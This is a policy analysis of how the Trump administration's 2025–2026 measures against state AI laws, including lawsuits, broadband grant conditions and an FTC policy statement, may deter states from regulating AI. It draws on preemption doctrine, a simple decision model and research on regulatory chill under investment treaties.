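# How federal litigation threats affect state experiments with AI risk rules

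## State AI rules, federal power over them, and the meaning of chill

Most binding U.S. rules on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) come from state governments, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. Since December 2025, the administration of President Donald Trump has tried to restrain the states without one, through lawsuits, threats to withhold grants, and agency statements that federal law already overrides some state rules. Early evidence is mixed on whether such threats can stop a state from trying a rule that no court has struck down. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado's legislature replaced its 2024 AI Act with a thinner law before any court had ruled on the suits against the 2024 act. Yet ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislatures were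 increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning to the states.

### What the state rules cover

The law firm Ropes & Gray counted 38 states that adopted AI laws in 2025. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted more than 149 key laws that Republican and Democratic governments in at least 40 states have passed since 2019.

A small but much-discussed group of state AI laws applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require them to disclose how they manage severe risks. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, calls SB 53 a light-touch law because every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires. A larger group covers automated decisions about people in hiring, lending or health care.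 Colorado's original act required companies to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination, and other states require a human to review an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. A third group covers chatbots and children. Texas requires disclosure when a consumer is dealing with an AI system, and California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

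### Grounds for attacking a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption. Sometimes Congress writes it into a statute, as in the Airline Deregulation Act, which forbids states to regulate airline prices, routes and services. Preemption can also be implied, either because Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for the states, or because a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists when nobody can obey both laws, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to do.

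The obstacle theory most helps an administration without a statute, but the U.S. Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020). Kansas had prosecuted unauthorized immigrants for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms, and the defendants argued that such prosecutions could upset federal enforcement priorities. The Court answered that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to "the Laws of the United States" and not to the preferences of federal officers. Eight years earlier, in *Arizona v. United States*, a majority had given real weight to federal enforcement memoranda when it struck down part of a state immigration law. According to an analysis on SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the Court, *Garcia* either rejected or limited that approach, so a little room for the older argument may remain.

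An executive order cannot displace a state law because it is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, not a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to issue. Bullock points out that Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, does not purport to preempt anything. The Brennan Center notes that the order also gives the Justice Department no new powers to sue. The department must base any suit on the Constitution or an existing federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI for a state rule to conflict with.

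That shortage explains the interest in the dormant Commerce Clause, which needs no statute. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that this limits the states even where Congress has not acted. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small stalls. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farms alike, but asked the Court to strike it down because of its effects outside California. The Court refused. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine is mainly concerned with discrimination against out-of-state business, and that many ordinary state laws affect behavior beyond the state's borders.

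The producers argued in the alternative under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court void an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices divided on this argument. Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Barrett, thought that no court could weigh farmers' financial losses against voters' moral concerns, and that voters may "try novel social and economic experiments." Sotomayor and Kagan kept the balancing test but found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. Barrett and the four justices who would have let the case continue thought that they had.

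*Ross* favors the states on AI because SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers wherever they are based. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that laws like the RAISE Act would fail the *Pike* test because they are unlikely to make anyone safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment and that the New York legislature reached the opposite conclusion. Bullock expects the frontier laws to survive a challenge on this ground. That seems right, though the passage about experiments that Bullock relies on had the support of only three justices. Six declined to abandon balancing, so a developer that could prove crushing nationwide costs might still have its challenge heard.

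The First Amendment is probably the greater danger for disclosure laws, because requiring a company to publish something compels speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have wide latitude to require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about their own services. Courts are much stricter about other compelled disclosures. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centers that objected to notices California made them post, and in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech and extremism. A frontier developer's account of its testing procedures seems to fall under *Zauderer*, but its published opinion on whether its model could cause a catastrophe is harder to classify.

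The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection threatens the laws on automated decisions. Since *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court has been very hostile to any official use of race. A challenger can argue that a duty to avoid unequal outcomes between racial groups pushes companies to adjust decisions by race. States can answer that Colorado's original act, for example, covered only differences that were already "unlawful" under other statutes. Justice Scalia predicted in 2009 that the Court would one day have to settle whether liability for unequal outcomes is compatible with equal protection, and it has not yet done so. The Justice Department has an unusual advantage in these cases because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private equal protection suit over race or sex as a full party.

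### What protects the states

Even Congress may not give a state orders. The Supreme Court developed this anticommandeering rule in cases about radioactive waste, handguns and gambling. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on handgun buyers. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) concerned a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting. Lower courts had held that New Jersey violated the law by repealing part of its own betting ban. The Supreme Court struck down the provision because it dictated what laws a state legislature could have.

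Congress can still preempt state law, but it must do so by regulating private parties directly, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* explains. A statute that set federal duties for AI developers and freed them from additional state duties would fit the airline model, while one that merely told legislatures to stop passing AI laws would invite a challenge under *Murphy*. The president, whose power to displace state law depends on Congress, cannot order California to repeal SB 53.

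The federal government can, however, pay states to do what it cannot order them to do, so states have less protection against funding conditions than against direct orders. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said that a spending condition must be clear and must relate to the purpose of the money, and that at some point pressure becomes compulsion. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven justices held that the Affordable Care Act had passed that point. The law threatened states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of an average state's budget.

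States can also object when an agency imposes a grant condition that Congress never wrote, and this argument has recently succeeded. In 2025 the Department of Transportation tried to make all its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. That November, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause. A state that lost broadband money over an AI law could make similar arguments, but Bullock identifies two obstacles. Congress exempted decisions under the main broadband grant program from the usual law of agency procedure, and it allowed courts to overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might get around both provisions, but this is uncertain.

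### From threat to judgment

The federal government can threaten a lawsuit with almost no effort, but getting a court order takes several steps. Under Trump's order, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026), the Commerce Department identifies a state law and refers it to the Justice Department, which sues, and a judge then has to grant an injunction.

Ropes & Gray lists three ways a challenge can reach court without the Justice Department suing first. A company can wait for a state to enforce the law and argue in its defense that the law is invalid. It can sue the responsible state official beforehand if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. Another state can also sue if it can show its own injury. In any of these cases, the federal government can support the challenger with a statement of interest, a filing that gives its view without making it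 a party. It did this in August 2026 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was suing over Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

Companies must obey a state law while a lawsuit against it proceeds, unless a court blocks the law. The quickest relief is a preliminary injunction, which suspends the law during the case. To get one, the challenger must show that it will probably win and that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judge also weighs the hardship on each side and the public interest. A final judgment takes longer, and appeals add more time. Californians voted for the pork law in November 2018, and the Supreme Court upheld it in May 2023. The lower courts had dismissed that case before trial.

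Two shortcuts avoid all this. In a consent judgment, the state and the federal government agree that a law is invalid and ask a judge to sign an order to that effect. This ends the law without a contest, and the order binds later officials unless a court lifts it. A state can also leave the law on the books and not enforce it, which Trump's order encourages. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes an instruction to federal agencies to consider making grants depend on a binding agreement by the state not to enforce its AI laws. Both shortcuts depend on state officials who would rather not fight. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, for example, disliked the state's AI Act enough to support federal preemption. Bullock doubted whether anyone would have standing to defend that law if the state's attorney general refused to.

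### What counts as chill

In this report, chill means a state's decision not to pass or enforce a rule, or to weaken or delay one, because it fears a federal response. The term comes from free-speech cases, where judges worry that the threat of punishment will deter lawful speech. Court decisions against state laws and preemption by Congress do not count as chill.

Chill can take four forms. A legislator may never introduce a bill, or a legislature may let it die, and this form is the hardest to see because it often leaves no record. A bill may be diluted, passing without its main duties, as when a requirement to test a system becomes a requirement to tell people that the system exists. A state may postpone a law's effective date, or hold a bill over to the next session to see what happens in court. Finally, a state may keep a law intact but bring no cases under it. Companies can rely least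 on this last form, since the next attorney general may decide to enforce the law.

The word "because" makes the definition difficult to apply, since bills die every year for lack of votes or money, or because industry lobbied against them. Colorado's legislature postponed its AI Act in August 2025, months before Trump signed the order, so the order cannot explain that delay.

A state can reasonably fear a federal threat even if it expects to win in court. Trump's order put any state that legislates on AI into potential conflict with the White House, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Bullock's analysis of the broadband grants suggests that the prospect of losing the money, or waiting years for it, could be enough to discourage some states, whatever the courts eventually decided. Because even a weak claim brings legal bills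 and frozen grants, a threat can deter a law that the courts would have upheld as easily as one they would have struck down.

If a state drops a bill that violates the First Amendment, it avoids a lawsuit and spares companies the cost of obeying an invalid law for the years a challenge might take. A defender of the federal campaign can fairly count that as a benefit. But if a state drops a bill that the courts would have upheld, it gives up a choice the Constitution left to it, for a reason no judge has approved. That is a loss to self-government even when the bill was a poor one (Bullock thinks Colorado's original act was "a pretty bad law"). The state and its neighbors also lose whatever they would have learned from trying it.

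Many bills belong partly in both groups. A court can often strike one unconstitutional section of a law and leave the rest in force, but a legislature that fears a lawsuit may drop the whole bill. Courts never rule on dropped bills, so assigning one to a group requires estimating how the case would have gone. Under current doctrine, states would probably win dormant Commerce Clause challenges to even-handed safety rules. Their chances are much less certain for rules that compel statements of opinion or require equalizing outcomes between racial groups.

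## The federal measures against state AI laws since December 2025

Most of the federal threats that state legislators must now weigh come from Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed five months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, two independent commissions and White House advisers. The Justice Department formed its litigation team on time and has since taken sides in at least two court cases. Most of the other work ran late, and by autumn 2026 the Commerce Department had still not decided which states, if any, would lose funding.

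### The administration's reasons

Trump's main complaint in the order is that states can create fifty different sets of rules, which start-ups can afford to follow less easily than large companies can. He also argues that some states push companies to build ideological bias into their models. His example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which he says might make a model give false results to avoid unequal outcomes between groups. His other objection is that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. These objections reflect his claim that American companies can win the competition with foreign adversaries only if they are free of "cumbersome regulation."

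Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, made a similar case in a letter to the Commerce secretary. According to Evans's office, they counted 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before, and asked the department to add specific ones to its list of burdensome laws.

The worry about cost is reasonable. Reading and obeying a law costs a ten-person firm about as much as it costs a much larger one, and a developer that sells one model nationwide may end up following the strictest state's rules everywhere. But the number of laws is a poor measure of that burden, because a law about a state agency's own use of AI costs a start-up nothing. The cost argument also applies poorly to the frontier safety laws. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in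 annual revenue.

Trump presented the order as a stopgap until Congress passes a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order's exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI apply only to the bill that White House advisers were to propose to Congress. The Justice Department may still sue over a child safety law, and the Commerce Department may still call one onerous.

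The measures differ in how much law stands behind them. For several, the order cites no statute at all.

| Measure | Who must act | Deadline | Statute cited in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force (section 3) | Attorney General | January 10, 2026 | None |
| List of "onerous" state laws (section 4) | Commerce secretary | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 902(b), on the duties of Commerce's telecommunications agency |
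| Conditions on leftover broadband money (section 5a) | Commerce secretary, through that agency | March 11, 2026 | 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f), the broadband grant law |
| Review of other discretionary grants (section 5b) | All departments and agencies | None | None |
| Proceeding on a federal disclosure standard (section 6) | Chair of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the Commerce list | None |
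| Statement on state laws and deceptive AI outputs (section 7) | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | March 11, 2026 | 15 U.S.C. 45, the ban on unfair and deceptive practices |
| Proposal for a preempting statute (section 8) | Two White House advisers | None | None |

### The task force and its court filings

The Attorney General set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the deadline. The founding memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws inconsistent with Trump's policy. The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and its members come from the department's senior offices, the Civil Division and the Office of the Solicitor General, which represents the government at the Supreme Court. The memo adds no legal theory to those in the order, which are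 the Commerce Clause, preemption by existing federal regulations, and anything else that makes a law unlawful. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads the last as allowing any legal basis the department can come up with.

The task force can challenge a state law without waiting for the Commerce Department to refer it. The order allows challenges to laws on the Commerce list "if appropriate" but does not limit the task force to them, and the Justice Department went to court without a list.

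The federal government has made two known filings against state AI laws. The Justice Department intervened in a suit against Colorado's 2024 act, which has since been replaced, and filed the August 2026 statement of interest supporting xAI against Minnesota's "nudify" ban. The Minnesota case was undecided when Raw Story reported the filing. The statement could not itself suspend the ban, so whether the ban stayed in force depended on how the judge treated xAI's own claims.

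In both cases the federal government joined a lawsuit that someone else had started. Joining takes the department little effort, but it means that its choice of targets has partly followed the choices of companies with the money and motive to sue. The Minnesota case also fits the stated reasons for the campaign less well than the Colorado one. A ban on fake nudes does not require a model to distort the truth for ideological reasons, and few people would name it first among the "most onerous and excessive laws" that Trump promised to check. A legislator could reasonably conclude that even a narrow, popular law is not safe from federal challenge, though one filing is weak evidence of a strategy.

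Neither filing concerns California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. If the department keeps following company plaintiffs, those laws may be fairly safe from it, because a developer that already publishes its safety protocols has little reason to sue over a duty to publish them. Two other parts of the order pose a greater danger to them. One requires the Commerce list to include laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment, and the other requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state ones.

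In November 2026 the Justice Department formed another AI task force. Unlike the January task force, which exists to challenge state laws, this one deals with misuse of AI. It coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and acts as the department's main link to the White House's AI body, the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

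### The missing list of "onerous" laws

The Commerce Department's list of offending state AI laws was due on March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on April 24 that the department had neither completed nor announced the list. The department also had not issued the broadband conditions, and the Federal Trade Commission had not produced its statement on deception. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* wrongly says that the department published the list on March 11 and included Colorado's act and SB 53, probably because the entry confuses the deadline with a publication date.

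According to later reporting on the broadband program, Commerce officials were still declining in June to say how they would treat states with AI laws, and in September the ineligible states had not yet been named.

A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the following weeks and months. Axios noted that it was hard for agencies to produce, in 90 days, novel policies that could survive in court. An official list would show which laws the government thinks are unlawful or excessive, and why. Without one, a state cannot find out whether the government objects to its law, and it has no decision to challenge. Meanwhile, White House staff have phoned legislators about individual bills, which Axios called an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach."

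The FCC has no fixed deadline, because its 90 days begin only when the list appears. Its legal authority to act would also be weak. Congress created the FCC to regulate communications by wire and radio, and the order cites no statute that gives the agency power over the companies that train AI models.

### Broadband money

The largest identified sum at stake is in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law to bring internet service to places that lack it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. In 2025 the Trump administration told states to favor the cheapest technology, whereas earlier rules had preferred fiber-optic cable. Partly for that reason, much of the money was left over. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be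 Used on New Bidding Round* (2026), NTIA expected to have $21 billion of the $42.45 billion budget left after approving every state's plan.

States had hoped to spend the remainder, which the order calls "non-deployment funds," on things other than building networks, such as teaching digital skills or helping people afford devices. Section 5 makes any state with a law on the Commerce list ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." It does not affect the money for construction.

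NTIA was supposed to publish this condition in March 2026, but that month the Commerce Department postponed all guidance on non-deployment funds. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reports that NTIA head Arielle Roth told a House subcommittee on June 30 that guidance would come "this summer," but that the agency had made "no final decision" on the AI notice. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had created the program to connect Americans and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI."

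NTIA finally issued a notice on September 3, but it covered only part of the money. States may run another round of bidding to serve homes and businesses that still lack service and were left out of the first round, a process that could take nine months. The notice leaves other uses to "subsequent guidance," according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), and the AI condition would have to appear in that guidance. The next day, the agency said the guidance was not coming right away, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026).

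The new round is unlikely to use up the leftover money. Researchers at ACLP, a telecommunications policy institute at New York Law School, estimated that it could use about $5.3 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *About 1 Million BEAD-Eligible Locations Remain, Researchers Say*. That would leave more than $15 billion. NTIA's internal count of eligible locations, about 477,000, is less than half the researchers' count, so actual spending could be even lower.

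No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law. The condition that would take the money away had not appeared by September, and NTIA approved every state's building plans, including those of the states with the most AI legislation. California and Illinois waited longest for approval. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, told Roth in June that it was hard to believe this was a coincidence, given that they were among the "bluest" states. Roth denied having orders to slow California's application or holding the state to a different standard. Even if Barragán was right, her complaint was about party politics, not AI.

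All the states, however, have gone without the use of $21 billion, and those with no AI laws have waited as long for their shares as California has. The delay therefore works poorly as a punishment for regulating AI, and it annoys the administration's allies. Deb Fischer, a Republican senator from Nebraska, wants some of the money for farm technology, and Richard Hudson, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, wants some for emergency call systems. On September 30, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that six senators, two of them Republicans, had written to the Commerce secretary to demand the overdue guidance.

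### California's bargain over broadband

California's dispute with NTIA over its building grant did not involve AI, but it suggests how a funding condition on AI laws might work. In November 2025, before Trump signed the order, NTIA put a clause, Condition 50, in the agreement that every state must sign. A state that signs promises not to enforce rules on broadband prices against the companies that receive the money, and not to enforce net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all websites and apps equally. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) tells those companies that the clause "creates an enforceable contractual right."

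Dayen (2026) calculates in *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* that the promise lasts 14 years. It covers everything the companies do in the state, not only the subsidized projects, and applies to laws the state has not yet passed. The grant was $1.42 billion, enough to connect 270,000 homes and businesses. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion by 2040.

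Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reported on November 3 that California was the last state to accept the federal broadband money, and that it challenged the conditions when it did. The state's utilities commission wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms were vague and did not override state law. According to Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, the administration gave the letter little weight.

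The dispute will probably be resolved only when California enforces one of the disputed rules against a company that holds a grant, which could then cite the contract. Until then, the state has its money and its laws, with some doubt about whether it can use both. A state facing an AI condition might try the same thing, since the non-enforcement agreements that section 5 of the order asks agencies to consider would be a similar kind of contract. A state with no conflicting AI law would instead have to agree not to enact one. Such terms could apply to far more money than BEAD provides. But the order only requires agencies to assess and determine whether they can impose these terms, with no deadline for doing so, and no state is known to have lost a grant as a result.

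### The Federal Trade Commission's deception theory

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. Trump had asked the agency to explain when Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices," overrides state AI laws.

*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the reasoning behind the proposal. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to answer users' questions accurately, so consumers expect this. Under this theory, a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives consumers and breaks federal law. Ordinary mistakes do not count, because the theory concerns deliberate design. If a state law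 requires the secret steering, a company cannot comply with both laws, so federal law overrides the state law.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a state holds the company liable when employers who use the software reject too many people from one racial group. The company might adjust the rankings to reduce its risk of liability. On the FTC's theory, the company has then deceived any employer who bought the software to find the best candidates and was never told about the adjustment. The company cannot defend itself by saying that it was trying to comply with state law.

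The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability through honest disclosure, which leaves a gap in its theory. The company in the example could tell employers about the adjustment and satisfy both governments. Federal and state law would truly conflict only if the state law required the steering and also forbade the company to mention it, and Colorado's did not. The FTC can reply that disclosure has to be prominent and persistent, which is difficult when a model serves millions of people for different purposes. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to argue also that laws like Colorado's are an obstacle to the aims of the FTC Act because they make hidden distortion more likely. That argument would be hard to win because the Supreme Court read arguments of that kind narrowly in *Kansas v. Garcia*. A judge would also be free to disagree with the FTC's policy statement, since it lacks the force of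 a regulation.

Other critics object to giving the FTC this role at all. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth" and urge the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Arnold & Porter expects companies to argue that terms such as "accuracy" and "ideological objectives" are too vague to follow, and that the design of a model's answers is protected speech. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

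The proposal threatens companies more directly than states. A business could face a federal investigation for following a state anti-discrimination law, which gives it a reason to lobby against the law or challenge it in court. A state may also gain little by backing down. Colorado had already repealed the law at the center of the dispute (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC also used the replacement as an example because it said the new law might still make companies liable for discrimination by their customers. The comment period closed on July 31, and the statement has no effect as policy until the commission adopts it.

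### Attempts at a preempting statute

Congress could settle most of these questions by passing a preemption law, which Republican leaders have tried to do several times. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The rules for budget bills required the ban to be tied to federal spending, so Senate Republicans rewrote it as a condition on new BEAD money. The Senate then voted 99–1 on July 1, 2025, to remove it. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and Trump signed the executive order soon afterward.

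The order's broadband condition closely resembles one that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. That supports Matsui's argument that Congress never agreed to such a condition. But courts usually give little weight to failed proposals, so a state would do better to rely on the text of the 2021 law.

The White House sent Congress its legislative recommendation in March 2026. Axios described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan, and doubted that Republicans could fit everything the White House wanted into one bill that would also attract Democrats. House Republicans said in April that they would turn to AI after data privacy. A draft called the Great American AI Act followed in June, but Congress has not enacted it. Matsui is a sponsor of a bill to repeal Trump's order.

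The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of the Congress that meets in January 2027. This makes a bill that simply removes state AI laws very unlikely before 2029. A bargain in which companies accept federal safety duties and states give up some of their own rules is still possible, but Democrats would have a large say in its terms. They could use spending bills to forbid AI conditions on broadband money. Repealing the executive order is harder, because Trump can veto the repeal and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. The order, the task force and the unfinished list can therefore outlast the Republican majority.

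## How a threat enters a legislature's decision and how its effect can be measured

Legislators vote on bills before they know what Washington will do, so federal threats can influence them even though the campaign has produced only two court filings and no known loss of grants. They have to weigh a lawsuit that may never come and a funding cut that no agency has yet imposed. A simple model shows how those possibilities can change a vote, and why a threat that stops a bill in one state may not stop the same bill in another.

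### A model of the decision

Suppose a legislature passes a bill only if this sum is greater than zero:

*b*(1 − *pw*) − *pc* − *rf* + *pd*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Value of having the law in force | 6 |
| *p* | Chance that the federal government sues | 0.5 |
| *w* | Chance that the state loses the suit | 0.4 |
| *c* | Cost of defending the law | 1 |
| *r* | Chance of losing federal money | 0.2 |
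| *f* | Amount of federal money at stake | 20 |
| *d* | Political reward for facing a suit from this administration (negative if it is a penalty) | 0, 3 or −3 |

The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real state. The state has a 20 percent chance of facing a suit and losing it, which lowers the expected value of the law from 6 to 4.8. Subtracting the expected cost of defending the law (0.5) and the expected loss of federal money (4) leaves only 0.3. Because this is still positive, a legislature that neither gains nor suffers politically from a suit passes the bill.

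A suit from the president's administration may help the state politicians who have to fight it if their voters dislike him. If that political reward is 3, the result rises to 1.8. A suit hurts legislators who belong to the president's party and fear his supporters in the next primary. If that political penalty is 3, the result falls to −1.2 and the bill fails. The law, the legal risk and the money are the same in all three cases, so the same threat should deter the president's allies more than his opponents.

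A threat can even encourage opponents, but the reward in the example is too small for that. It leaves the bill worth 1.8, compared with 6 if nobody had threatened the state. The threat of a lawsuit makes a bill more attractive only if the reward, *d*, is greater than *bw* + *c*, which is 3.4 here. If federal money is also at risk, *d* must be above 11.4. Open defiance is therefore most likely where little money is at stake, or where the law would do so little in practice that losing it in court would hardly matter, so some defiant bills may be mostly symbolic.

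Most of the deterrence in the example comes from the risk of losing broadband money. Without that risk, even the president's allies would pass the bill, with a result of 2.8. They drop it once they think the chance of losing the money is at least 14 percent, while his opponents drop it at 29 percent. The Commerce Department's missed deadlines should therefore have weakened the threat during 2026, at least among legislators who took the delay as a sign that the broadband condition might never come.

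A strong legal case may not save the bill either. Even if the state were certain to win in court, the president's allies would gain exactly zero from passing it, so they would not pass it.

The legislature may also be able to pass a weaker bill. Suppose that version is worth 3 instead of 6, but cuts the chance of a suit to 0.1 and the chance of losing money to 0.02. For the politically neutral legislature, the expected value is about 2.4, compared with 0.3 for the full bill. The president's opponents also do better with the weaker bill, at 2.7 compared with 1.8, and his allies can pass it too. With no threat, all three legislatures would choose the full bill. This result depends little on the exact numbers, since a legislature has a reason to weaken a bill whenever doing so removes more risk than value. A researcher who counted only bills that failed would miss this effect.

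### What the model leaves out

Legislators do not know *p*, *w* or *r* and may guess badly. Much of the research on how governments behave under this kind of uncertainty concerns investment treaties. More than 3,000 treaties protect foreign investors. Most let an investor take a government to private arbitrators and demand compensation for a regulation that harms its business, a process called investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS). The arbitrators can award money but cannot strike down a regulation, so any effect on the regulation itself comes mainly from the government's reaction. Researchers call a government's retreat from regulation under this pressure "regulatory chill."

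*Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) distinguishes three forms of regulatory chill. In "internalization chill," officials try to avoid disputes before they draft a policy. In "threat chill," a government drops or weakens a proposal after an investor threatens a claim. In "cross-border chill," a claim against one country delays the same policy in others. All three could occur among American states.

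Defenders of ISDS argue that a government with an honest public purpose need not fear a claim. Tienhaara replies that treaty terms such as "fair and equitable treatment" are vague, arbitrators need not follow earlier rulings, and officials with little time or expertise cannot tell a serious threat from a bluff. A threat is therefore stronger when officials don't know the law. State legislators face a similar problem while the Commerce Department's list is missing.

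Winning can also be expensive. Governments spend an average of nearly $5 million on litigation in these cases, according to *Political Risk and International Investment Law* (Moehlecke and Wellhausen 2022), and arbitrators regularly make winning governments pay part of the costs. Uruguay acknowledged that it could not have defended its cigarette-packaging rules against the tobacco company Philip Morris without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg. American states are better placed to defend their laws because each has an attorney general with a permanent legal staff.

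The model also treats the decision as a single event, although states and Washington deal with each other repeatedly. A state that gives way may invite more demands, and an administration that never carries out its threats loses credibility. The administration can also sue one state mainly to frighten the others. Australia is a fairly small market for cigarettes, but it was the first country to require plain packaging, and Philip Morris had reason to fear that others would copy it. When the chemical company Dow challenged Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide, it asked for only 2 million Canadian dollars, less than the average cost of taking part in such a case. Several observers concluded that Dow hoped to deter other Canadian governments that were considering similar bans, but Tienhaara finds no sign that it did.

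Companies can also use the federal government's threat when they lobby, without having to sue anyone themselves. *Large Corporations and Investor-State Arbitration* (Rao, 2023) found that large firms were no more likely than smaller ones to win damages, but that governments more often repealed or amended the measures large firms challenged. Its case studies suggest that this is because large firms combine their claims with lobbying, domestic lawsuits and diplomacy. During the fight over plain packaging in Australia, the tobacco industry ran advertisements warning that the law would waste taxpayers' money on litigation. An AI company's lobbyist can make the same argument to a state committee, adding that the bill could cost the state its broadband money.

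### Why chill is hard to measure

Bills that are never written leave no record, so the best evidence on this hidden stage comes from interviews. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott, two Canadian law professors, interviewed 51 policy insiders, mostly current or former officials. *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, their summary for the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes how government lawyers in Ontario reviewed environmental proposals for the risk of investment treaty claims and changed some of them before a minister saw them. A former adviser to the provincial cabinet thought that the average minister would deny any chilling effect, while an honest government lawyer would admit it. Van Harten and Scott suspect that governments react visibly to the first few claims against them and then learn to screen proposals quietly, which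 would leave less public evidence as the effect becomes routine.

The same officials described limits to the effect. Ontario restricted lawn pesticides in 2008 despite the risk of a claim, but most of the interviewees who raised the example doubted that the law would have passed without overwhelming public support. In the model, this corresponds to a very high *b*.

By contrast, Côté's study of Canadian regulators, *Is It Chilly Out There*, found weak support for the chill hypothesis, and few of the federal officials Côté interviewed knew much about ISDS. Tienhaara thinks both findings may be correct, because a regulator who has never heard of ISDS may still work under lawyers who have. Likewise, an interviewer who spoke only to state legislators could miss the advice they received from legislative lawyers or the attorney general's office.

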